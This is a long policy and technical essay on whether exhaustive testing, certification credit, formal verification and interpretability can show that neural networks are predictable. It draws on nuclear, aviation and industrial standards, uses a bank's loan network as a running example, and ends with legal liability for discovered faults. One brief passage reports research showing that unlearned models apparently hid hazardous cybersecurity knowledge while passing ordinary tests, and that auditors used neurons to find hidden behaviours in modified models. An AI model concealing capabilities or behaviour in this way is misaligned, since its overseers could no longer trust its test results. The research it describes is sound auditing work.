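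Real tests are often slower. In *Specification of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study*, Elks, Deloglos and colleagues (2018) calculated that the third case, with 36 conditions, would take about 2.2 years at 1,000 tests a second and produce 687 gigabytes of results. A single fragment of ordinary control software could have that many conditions. Elks and colleagues concluded that the NRC's criterion suited only extremely simple systems and had "never proven to be practical" for a typical device.

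Nuclear Automation Engineering told the NRC in 2020 that a continuously varying input, such as pressure, has infinitely many test points, so no finite set of tests could clear a device in the most important safety category. The physical signal does have infinitely many possible values, but the digital part of a device receives only rounded ones. A 12-bit converter produces 4,096 values, so two inputs converted this way give about 16.8 million combinations. Testers could cover those, though they would still have to deal with the timing of changes and with faults in the converter.

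A small trained network could pass a test of this kind. If it had 16 on/off inputs and no memory, engineers could list all 65,536 outputs and compare them with the required ones. The NRC's testing criterion does not exclude logic produced by training, although the agency's other software quality requirements would still apply. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, it would still matter that the network's method came from data.

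The bank's loan network is far too large to test exhaustively. If it took 30 inputs of 32 bits each, there would be 2⁹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁸⁹. The NRC also expects testers to check the output in every case, and the bank, unlike the door chip's maker, has no list of correct answers to check against. Nobody can state the correct probability of default for every conceivable applicant.

### Devices kept small enough to test

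The clearest nuclear example of this exemption is a priority module in the US EPR, a reactor design submitted to the NRC. The module selects which command a piece of equipment follows when different systems send conflicting ones. According to Muhlheim and Wood, the applicant committed to "100 percent combinatorial testing" of the module, and NRC staff then agreed that the applicant did not have to analyse how the plant would respond to a common-cause software failure in it. The applicant did analyse such a failure in the reactor's larger protection system.

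The exemption thus went to a component with a narrow job, while the more complicated software stayed under the full analysis. This is consistent with engineers keeping some devices simple so that they can qualify them, but it doesn't show that this was the motive. A priority module has little to do, so its designers might have kept it small without any regulatory reward.

Westinghouse built a replacement chip in a way that also made testing easier. Its engineers tested individual blocks of logic, then added them one at a time, testing the chip after each addition. They ran 225,000 test patterns on the assembled chip, covering all its functions and 99.8% of its internal connection points. The NRC accepted this as evidence that the chip met its quality requirements, a narrower conclusion than that common-cause failure could be removed from the analysis.

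The nuclear industry relies on diversity for most larger systems. Elks and colleagues list its drawbacks as high costs, added complexity and expensive validation, and warn that without a cheaper way to qualify digital devices, nuclear plants may miss benefits that other industries already have. The exemption for fully tested devices has therefore done little to encourage better analysis of complicated software, and mainly rewards designers who can avoid complexity.

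Even a complete set of tests can miss a serious error, because tests compare a device with its specification. If the specification has a valve opening at the wrong pressure, a device that opens it at that pressure will pass every test. Muhlheim and Wood therefore recommend combining full testing with a sound development process. They also found it unclear whether "100% testing" allowed makers to test modules separately and then combine them.

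Researchers have tried to make the criterion more practical by testing only selected combinations of inputs. For example, testing every combination of ten on/off inputs takes 1,024 tests, but six well-chosen tests can cover every setting of every pair. Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues applied this approach to a digital pressure sensor in *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study* (2019). Their tests exposed cases where a filtering function returned infinity or an invalid number, and they judged that the method had strong potential.

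This works well if most faults depend on only a few inputs at a time. That assumption is reasonable for much hand-written control software, where a fault is often in one branch of the program. It is much less safe for the loan network, because training can make a score depend on dozens of facts at once.

### Letting a proof replace tests

Aircraft software falls under a separate standard, DO-178C, which RTCA published in 2011. It has no category for simple software. The number of objectives developers must meet depends on how much harm a failure could do, with 71 for the most critical software and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

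Aviation software developers test against written requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical software, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with 36 independent conditions may need as few as 37 tests to meet this rule, compared with about 69 billion to try every combination. Regulators accept the smaller number because they also examine how the developer wrote and reviewed the software. Elks and colleagues found that the NRC's definition lacks guidance on reducing the number of cases to test, and they cite commercial aviation and railways as industries that have provided it.

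A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use formal verification for some of these objectives. Suppose a function must never move a control surface more than 25 degrees. Tests would try a selection of airspeeds and pilot commands. A proof could cover all of them, so the developer could drop the tests it replaces. The developer must still run some tests on the actual hardware, because a proof about code depends on assumptions about the processor and the software that translates the code for it.

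For the regulator to trust the proof, the developer must write the property in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false.

The proof tool also needs scrutiny, since a bug in it could hide a fault that the omitted tests would have caught. Under a companion standard, DO-330, developers of highly critical software must qualify a tool to a stricter level if its results replace other checks than if they only supplement them.

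Airbus obtained this kind of credit before DO-333 existed, when it used a proof tool called Caveat to replace unit tests (tests of individual functions) for some critical software on the A380. *Testing or Formal Verification*, a 2013 article by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, covers this work and similar work at Dassault Aviation, and describes formal verification as a cost-effective alternative to testing.

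Proving a narrow property of software can take little computing time. In 2003, an analyser called Astrée took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer to prove that 132,000 lines of flight-control software for the Airbus A340 were free of run-time errors such as division by zero. That excludes the years researchers spent developing the analyser and adapting it to this kind of program. The proof didn't show that the software would steer the aircraft correctly.

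Credit is most useful when a company can use the same tool repeatedly. Suppose that unit tests take 100 engineer-days on each project, proofs take 60, and qualifying the tool takes another 80 the first time. The company spends 40 extra days on its first project, breaks even after the second, and saves 40 days on each later project if it doesn't have to requalify the tool. The company can calculate this in advance, which is harder for an exemption that depends on understanding everything.

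### Known faults and long service in industrial equipment

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems in places such as factories and refineries. It sets four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. One of its hardware rules comes unusually close to rewarding knowledge directly. A component is "type A" if engineers know how all its parts can fail, can completely determine how it behaves after a fault, and have reliable data on its failures. All other components are "type B".

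When 60% to 90% of a component's failures are harmless or detectable, a single type A component can support a function up to safety level 2, but a single type B component only up to level 1. The maker of the type B component could reach level 2 by adding a redundant channel or better fault detection, both of which cost money. Components with a microprocessor are normally type B. The rule concerns hardware faults, so explaining a neural network's weights would not make the computer running it a type A component.

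IEC 61508 also gives credit for components proven in use. The maker needs detailed records showing that the component has worked reliably in similar conditions. If failures occur at a constant average rate, showing with 95% confidence that there is less than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A single device would need about 342 years of continuous operation to reach that total, which 342 devices could reach together in a year.

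This route requires no knowledge of why a device works, so it could suit a widely used neural network better than an exemption based on understanding. But the evidence applies only to the version and conditions in the records, so a maker that retrains the network or sells it for a different task may have to start collecting evidence again. US nuclear reviewers also consider operating experience. A qualitative assessment based partly on that experience can remove a common-cause failure from analysis, but only for less important equipment, such as a control-room chiller, and not for the system that shuts down the reactor.

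### How these fields treat machine learning

The table of software techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. People often describe this as a ban on AI, but a maker can depart from the advice by justifying the decision to an assessor. The entry covers only fault correction and predates modern neural networks, so it provides little guidance on using one to detect a person near a machine.

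The standards committee has been preparing a third edition, while a separate group has worked on AI. The group's 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, divides AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify the properties it needs and suitable methods for achieving them. For Class III, developers cannot yet identify those properties and methods. Better interpretability or verification methods could help move a technology from Class III to Class II. However, the report is not a binding standard, and a better class does not exempt a product from any duty.

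Aviation has developed more detailed guidance. Existing rules for aircraft software fit neural networks badly. A short program can run a network with millions of weights, so a few tests might exercise every line of the program while revealing almost nothing about how the network behaves. Developers must also trace code back to written requirements, but they usually cannot say which requirement a particular weight fulfils.

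The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. Under its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, a developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent those conditions, and checks that the trained model performs reliably on new data. The developer must verify the model again after converting it to run on aircraft hardware. A proof can contribute to this evidence. In a joint project, EASA and Collins Aerospace used formal methods to check a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. One property they checked was monotonicity, which here means that more signs of wear never lengthen the estimate.

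EASA treats explainability as a requirement in addition to learning assurance, not as a substitute for it. Engineers and accident investigators need explanations that help them examine the system, while pilots and air traffic controllers need ones they can use during their work. EASA also accepts that developers may be unable to understand a system's inner workings well enough. They can then reduce the remaining risk in other ways, for example by monitoring the system and switching to a conventional backup. As with the watchdog timer, outside protection can substitute for some understanding. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on proposals for trustworthy AI, as a step from this guidance towards formal rules.

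A joint group from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has also been working on an industry standard since 2019, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025. Its first version concentrates on models that developers train and then freeze, so an aircraft would not carry a model that keeps learning in flight. Freezing a model makes it easier to test and control, but the developer still has to show that it works.

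### Which gives the better incentive?

An exemption can be very valuable, but developers usually get it only at the end of the work. Engineers who have tested half of the possible cases for a device with 64 bits of input still do not meet the NRC's criterion. They could meet it sooner by building a smaller device. Certification credit, by contrast, can reward each useful result. A developer who proves five of ten properties may be able to drop the tests for those five, even if nobody can explain the rest of the system.

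Credit also has a weakness, since it can save a company only the work a regulator would otherwise require. Airbus gained from proofs because they replaced many expensive tests it would otherwise have had to run. A maker of exempt medical software gains nothing comparable because the FDA does not require it to submit test results before sale. To adapt graded credit to AI law, legislators would first have to decide what firms must do to earn approval without it.

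The aviation approach is also harder to apply to larger networks. Engineers can state precisely what a small controller should do, and researchers have proved useful properties of the compact networks designed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Nobody has a comparable specification for a language model that answers questions on any subject. A developer could prove a narrow property of such a model, such as a limit on how much one small change to the input can alter a particular output, but that proof would replace very few of the tests a regulator might reasonably want.

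Interpretability findings are also harder to credit than the results of a proof tool, which can earn credit because a regulator can check that its method is sound. Engineers can test a finding about the loan network's internal units on thousands of applicants, but that does not prove it holds for the next one. To credit such evidence, a regulator would need to measure how often these explanations are wrong and set a limit on errors beyond which it would require the ordinary tests again.

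## Can current methods show that a model is predictable?

Researchers can prove narrow properties of small networks for every input in a defined range. For the largest language models, they can describe what many individual parts do but cannot yet use those descriptions to predict how the model will behave. A regulator that asked for evidence of predictability could therefore get a lot of it for the bank's loan network but little for a general-purpose chatbot.

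### How a solver proves something about a network

Many networks are built from units that apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network is hard to reason about because of ReLU's bend at zero. The rest is multiplication and addition, which mathematicians have long known how to reason about.

Suppose a toy network takes one number x between 0 and 1. One unit computes max(0, 2x − 1), another computes max(0, 1 − 2x), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A quick check adds the highest value each unit can reach, which is 1, and gets an upper bound of 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because the units never reach their highest values together. A solver therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0.5, the second unit gives zero and the output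 is 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below 0.5, the first unit gives zero and the output is 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible x, which completes the proof.

Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this growth as a major obstacle. The solver Reluplex avoids much of it by delaying the splits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary.

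*Reluplex* (2017) tried the solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The prototype uses 45 networks of 300 units each, which take in five numbers about the drone and another aircraft and advise whether to turn. One property the solver checked is, roughly, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. Some of the original checks took seconds, others days, and a few never finished.

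### What solvers can handle now

Since 2020, researchers have compared their solvers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a round in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The problems still included the 186 ACAS Xu checks, now with a limit of 116 seconds each. The table gives a selection.

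| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays safe from every state in a bounded region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys ten safety rules |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | The estimate is stable, moves in the right direction and stays in an expected range |
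| Small image transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | A slight change to every pixel leaves the label the same |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changing one pixel, several or all of them leaves the label the same |

Tool developers and other researchers proposed these problems. A tool that ran out of time scored nothing, so a network can appear in the table even if nobody proved the property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. It works much like the method in the toy example, calculating bounds quickly on a graphics processor and splitting cases where the bounds are too loose.

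The 138 million parameters of VGGNet-16 could easily mislead a regulator, because the property for that network concerns only one photograph and the images very close to it. Even a successful proof would not apply to the next photograph. The monotonicity check for the component-life network is similarly limited, since it starts from a recorded set of sensor readings, shifts them by 5 to 20%, and covers nothing further away. The control tasks at the top of the table come closest to what a regulator would want, because the property has to hold everywhere in the region, but those networks have at most six inputs.

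The bank's loan network is near the small end, with perhaps 30 inputs and a few thousand weights. The bank has a fair chance of proving monotonicity for every possible applicant, especially if it trained the network with that check in mind. But making a network easier to check can reduce its accuracy. The competition's image transformers had only two or three layers to keep them checkable, and they labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

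One set of problems involved checking that a chatbot would recognise when someone was asking whether it was human, however the person phrased the question. For each sentence, the designers used a language model to turn the sentence and several rephrasings into lists of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box containing all of them. A solver then had to prove that a small network, with 128 hidden units, gave every point in the box the same classification. The proof would not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or a rephrasing that fell outside the box. This could still be a sensible way to certify a filter placed in front of a chatbot, but it would not test the chatbot itself.

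Solvers also make mistakes, which matters if a regulator waives tests based on their results. Under the competition's strict rules, one tool, which searches by sampling and does not promise sound proofs, gave 55 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Two other tools gave five and two such results. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that, because of rounding, broke a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. They hope eventually to require every solver to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon.

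### Turning an explanation into a proof

A solver can check a network that nobody understands. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), funded by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), tried to use an explanation of how a network works to shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each started from different random settings and had one layer and about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could also run all of them and measure the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

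The researchers first worked out how one transformer found the largest number in a list, then confirmed that the others worked the same way. A transformer's attention mechanism assigns a weight to each item in the input. Here, each increase of 1 in a number multiplied its weight by about 3.4, and the transformer copied the number with the most weight. Given 12, 40, 7 and 39, it would put about 77% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, so it would answer 40.

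Next they wrote a program that takes a transformer's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy. They proved that, for any transformer of this design, the program's figure is never higher than the true accuracy. Then they ran the program on each of the 151 transformers. The proof consists of the mathematical argument and the record of that calculation.

The explanation determines what the program can skip. For example, the order of the four numbers hardly affects these transformers, so the program can assume the worst order instead of trying each one. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program makes the most pessimistic assumption. A mistaken explanation would therefore give a uselessly low figure, such as 5%, but never a false guarantee. A regulator could accept the result without deciding whether the researchers had understood the network correctly, which removes the main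 objection to crediting interpretability findings.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof. The table compares four of them, using the number of calculations to measure length.

| Proof | Approximate calculations | Proved minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the transformer's overall structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
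| The same, without one technique for tightening the bound | 2 million | 34.9% |

Knowing how the transformer's parts fit together made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the full explanation made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the guarantee to 70%, because the explanation was only approximately true and the program had to use the worst case for whatever the explanation didn't capture. With proofs of the same length, transformers that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get better guarantees.

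Assuming the worst case also caused the method's main difficulty. When the researchers simplified several steps of the calculation separately, each simplification introduced a small error. These errors mostly did not build up, but nobody could explain why, so the proof had to allow for the worst combination. That combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why errors stay small. The problem would be severe in a deep model. If an unexplained error could at worst double at each layer, a proof about a 60-layer model would have to allow for an error about 10¹⁸ times its original size.

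Later work has mostly used compact proofs to grade explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied small networks trained on a problem in abstract algebra. Other researchers had already explained these networks, but the paper's new explanation gave shorter proofs of better guarantees, which suggested that the earlier explanations had missed part of the mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool for breaking a larger model's activity into readable pieces.

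ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average error from its weights without running any examples, and needs less computation than sampling for the same precision. The method could eventually help with rare failures, which samples seldom contain. So far it works on wide, untrained networks, and its estimates would not count as proofs.

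The loan network is very different from a transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. It has no list of correct answers, and an applicant could not learn from a guaranteed average whether her own score was sound. But the method works with any precisely defined measure. A bank could in principle use it to guarantee a limit on how often extra debt lowers the predicted risk. Nobody appears to have tried this on a commercial model.

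### How much of a large model can researchers explain?

Estimates of how much of a neural network researchers understand range from almost all of a large language model to almost none of a tiny one, depending on what counts as understanding.

ARC uses a very strict standard for understanding a model. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32. *AlgZoo* argues that researchers will probably have to find it easy to understand models with a few hundred parameters before they can fully understand one with billions.

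Researchers who count understandable parts are far more optimistic. For years, many researchers thought that language models represented unrelated concepts with the same neuron, a single unit in a layer, so they trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation could be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder units. That made it more plausible to study the network directly.

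In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the improvement comes from better tools and some from newer models. The figures are preliminary, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be before it is ignored.

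The company's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons against what the neurons did. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied in a model with 35 billion parameters. Another model then used the description to judge whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. False alarms could still be common in practice. If mistakes were equally likely on both kinds of passage, then for a neuron that responds to one passage in 1,000, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real response.

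The researchers also replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description. For strong activations, the simulation recovered 73% of the performance lost when the neuron was removed. When they switched off the weakest 92% of activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model's prediction of any one word therefore depends mostly on a fairly small set of neurons.

The number of neurons needed for each token grows as models get larger. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same loss of performance fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The model that Goodfire tested needed 320 neurons in each layer. If a model had 40 such layers,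 a complete account of one token would involve 12,800 neurons and the connections between them. An engineer could look up what each neuron does and still have trouble predicting the next token.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs because it activates on texts about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved were related to that fact.

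These figures describe a model's parts, but a regulator would want to know about its behaviour. Nobody has shown that a person who reads the descriptions of all the neurons in Qwen3-32B can predict its answers to new questions better than someone who has used it for a week. The unexplained 2 to 4% might also matter disproportionately. A fault that appears only in unusual circumstances could depend on a few neurons that rarely activate, and these are the hardest to describe from examples.

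Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the lack of understanding of how models work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", though he also thinks researchers could overcome it.

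Goodfire could still be right despite the change of priorities. Individual neurons may turn out to be easy to read while models as a whole remain hard to predict. For the next few years, though, regulators should expect interpretability researchers to find faults in a model more often than they prove that it has none.

Interpretability is already useful for finding faults. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a companion post by Shone and Dunlap, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models would have passed an ordinary test because they gave worse answers. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons helped auditors discover hidden behaviours in modified models, although neurons usually detected harmful text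 less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. A regulator could reasonably give weight to this kind of evidence when a developer claims to have removed something dangerous.

### Can extracted rules stand in for the network?

A bank that cannot explain the neural network it uses for loan decisions might extract a few dozen rules from it and offer those as the explanation. Researchers usually measure how well such rules imitate a network by their fidelity, the share of test cases on which the two agree. When the outputs are numerical scores, they might use the average difference between the two sets of scores instead. Fidelity is different from accuracy, since rules that copy a network perfectly also copy its mistakes.

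A high fidelity figure can mean very little. If the network refuses 5% of applicants, a single rule that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time and is wrong about every refusal. The bank should at least report fidelity separately for approvals, refusals, and applicants close to the boundary. Rudin's paper against explaining opaque models similarly argues that an explanation that matches the model nine times out of ten is wrong the tenth time, and the reader cannot tell when.

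The extracted rules are less reliable for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose few past applicants had debts above 60% of their income, and the highest threshold in the rules is 55%. The rules treat someone with debts of 150% of income exactly like someone with debts of 60%. The network might give the more indebted applicant a far higher risk, or even a lower one, because its training data contained almost no similar examples. Fidelity measured on past applicants would not show this disagreement. If a recession brought in many heavily indebted applicants, the bank would have more need to predict the network's behavior, but the rules would be a poor guide to it.

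Some extraction methods reduce this problem by inventing new cases and running the network on them. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) did this to build decision trees, which lead to an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The bank can run its network as often as it likes, so it could include applicants with debts of 150%. But the bank has to guess which unfamiliar cases will matter, and with 30 inputs it cannot try every combination.

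Verification offers a better answer for small networks. One set of problems in VNN-COMP 2025 concerned a network of 203,000 parameters that steers a taxiing aircraft. A collection of linear formulas, each covering one region of the possible inputs, approximated the network. The solvers had to check whether the network's output always stayed within a stated margin of the formula for that region. With such a proof, a bank could say that its rules and its network differ by at most, say, two percentage points of predicted risk for any applicant within the range covered. But the aircraft network had only four inputs, and a network with 30 would probably need far more regions.

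How much faithfulness matters depends on what the bank does with the rules. If it keeps the network and shows the rules to supervisors, any disagreement between the two makes the explanation misleading. If it replaces the network with the rules, anyone can read and test them directly, and faithfulness matters only if the bank wants to rely on evidence it collected for the network. Replacement is therefore the more dependable way to get a predictable system, but it may reduce accuracy, and the rules have an awkward legal status under the EU AI Act.

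### Proofs about the world

A proof about a network does not establish that using it is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for showing that a system is safe to use, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In some versions, the verifier checks each plan the AI proposes, so nobody has to understand how the AI came up with it.

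Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proponents of formal verification promise too much. A proof is about symbols, and its conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. Dickson argued that the threats people most worry about involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even a good model would need precise data about starting conditions, and those data are usually unavailable. Dickson also doubted that advanced AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

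The gap arises even in simple cases, such as another VNN-COMP problem where the task was to prove that a network would keep a small drone stable. Solvers handle ReLU units more easily than the trigonometry in the real equations of flight, so the designers replaced those equations with a second network trained to approximate how the drone moves. A successful proof would show that the controller stabilises the drone as the second network models it. Whether it stabilises a real drone depends on how good the approximation is, and on wind, worn motors and anything else the designers left out.

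Engineers routinely accept such gaps. Aircraft makers, for example, back up proofs about software with tests on the hardware. For a controller with a few inputs and well-understood physics, the programme looks like a demanding extension of existing practice, and wider safety margins would mostly answer Dickson's objections. The objections are much harder to answer for a general-purpose assistant. To prove that a chatbot's medical advice never harms anyone, a developer would need a mathematical model of how patients respond to advice, and nobody is close to having one. The loan network is somewhere in between. The bank can define monotonicity, but to prove that its lending would stay profitable, it would need a reliable model of the economy.

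### What changes when AI can write the proofs?

When Dalrymple and Dickson were writing, the labour of producing formal proofs was itself a serious obstacle, but it has shrunk quickly. In 2026, AI systems wrote large mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step.

Gross and colleagues had to devise their 102 proof strategies and the mathematics behind them for a single toy task. An AI system could now try thousands of strategies on a new network and keep whichever gives the best guarantee. It could also help verify the solvers, so that a regulator would no longer have to worry about wrong answers from them. A small, independent program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. A supervisor would find running that check much easier than judging whether a bank's explanation of its network was sincere.

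Proofs that take less compute do not help if the property is false, and trained networks often violate the properties people want them to have. More than 40% of the problems that α,β-CROWN settled in 2025 ended in a counterexample, although the researchers who proposed the problems had planted some of these counterexamples. A property can also be true but have no proof short enough to find or check. If Gross and colleagues are right that nobody can concisely explain why errors in a network stay small, greater mathematical skill may not help.

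Someone also has to decide exactly what to prove. "The network treats applicants fairly" has several reasonable formal meanings, and some of them conflict. Mathematicians usually agree on the precise statement of a conjecture, so they have little to dispute once a computer has accepted a proof. A bank, however, could ask for a proof of whichever meaning of fairness is easiest to prove. A supervisor would then need legal and practical judgement to decide whether the formal statement captured what the law requires. An AI system can suggest statements and point out their odd consequences, but it cannot decide what the public is entitled to expect from a lender.

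Making proofs easier to produce may or may not make interpretability work more valuable. If an AI system can prove a network's properties by search alone, a firm can get its guarantee without anyone understanding the network, and will have less reason to pay for an explanation. But if keeping proofs about larger networks short enough requires a mechanistic explanation, as it did for the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, firms will need that explanation to get the guarantee. The evidence that proofs require such explanations comes almost entirely from toy models.

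## Can finding out what a model does increase its maker's legal exposure?

A firm that studies its own model may discover a fault and create a record that it knew. If the fault later hurts someone, that record can help the victim in court. Firms may therefore have a legal reason not to look for faults. This reason is much stronger where not knowing would protect the firm from liability than where it would be liable either way.

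### How a finding can hurt the firm that made it

Suppose a company sells an app that uses a neural network to recommend insulin doses to diabetic patients. An engineer studying the network's internal units finds that it mostly ignores signs of weak kidneys. Patients with weak kidneys clear insulin slowly, so the app may be recommending too much for them. The engineer reports this in a memo, but the company is busy with a product launch and doesn't act on it.

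When such a patient collapses after an overdose, her lawyer can ask a court to make the company hand over the memo. The jury may then see the overdose as the result of a danger the company knew about rather than as an accident. The memo may also have started the 30-day period that US device makers generally have to report a malfunction that could cause serious injury if it happened again.

The best-known American example is the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness. In 1978 a California jury awarded a badly burned passenger $125 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

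*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports, citing evidence from cyber insurance, that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason to think AI will be different. Hiring investigators through a lawyer does not always keep their findings secret. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give the investigators' report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway.

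Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that must publish what they learn about their products' risks and firms that may withhold it. They found that forced disclosure can leave the public with less information, because firms stop studying the risks. For example, buyers might pay $90 for a product they know to be safe, $50 for one they know to be risky and $70 if they can't tell, with the two kinds equally common. A firm that must publish its findings will get either $90 or $50 after a study, an average of $70, so it gains nothing by paying for one. A firm that can publish good news and withhold bad news will get either $90 or $70, an average of $80, as long as its silence doesn't make buyers suspicious. They found the same effect when firms are liable only for negligence, but not under strict liability, where a firm pays for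 the harm its product causes even if it was careful.

Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, applies a similar concern to AI, arguing that ordinary users can't foresee how a model will go wrong, and that the developers who could foresee it with enough work have the least incentive to do that work. Rane wants regulators to require testing as well as disclosure. Mandatory testing avoids the problem in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because a firm can't choose ignorance if the law makes it run the study. But a regulator can only require a study it can describe, and nobody has yet written a standard for mechanistic interpretability.

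*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues, from cases in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure. This is plausible for a developer that acts on what it finds. If the insulin company had corrected the network within a week, its memo would have been good evidence of care.

### The EU's rules on defective products

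The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires a manufacturer to compensate the victim of a defect even if the manufacturer did not know about it. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer's knowledge still affects what each side can prove.

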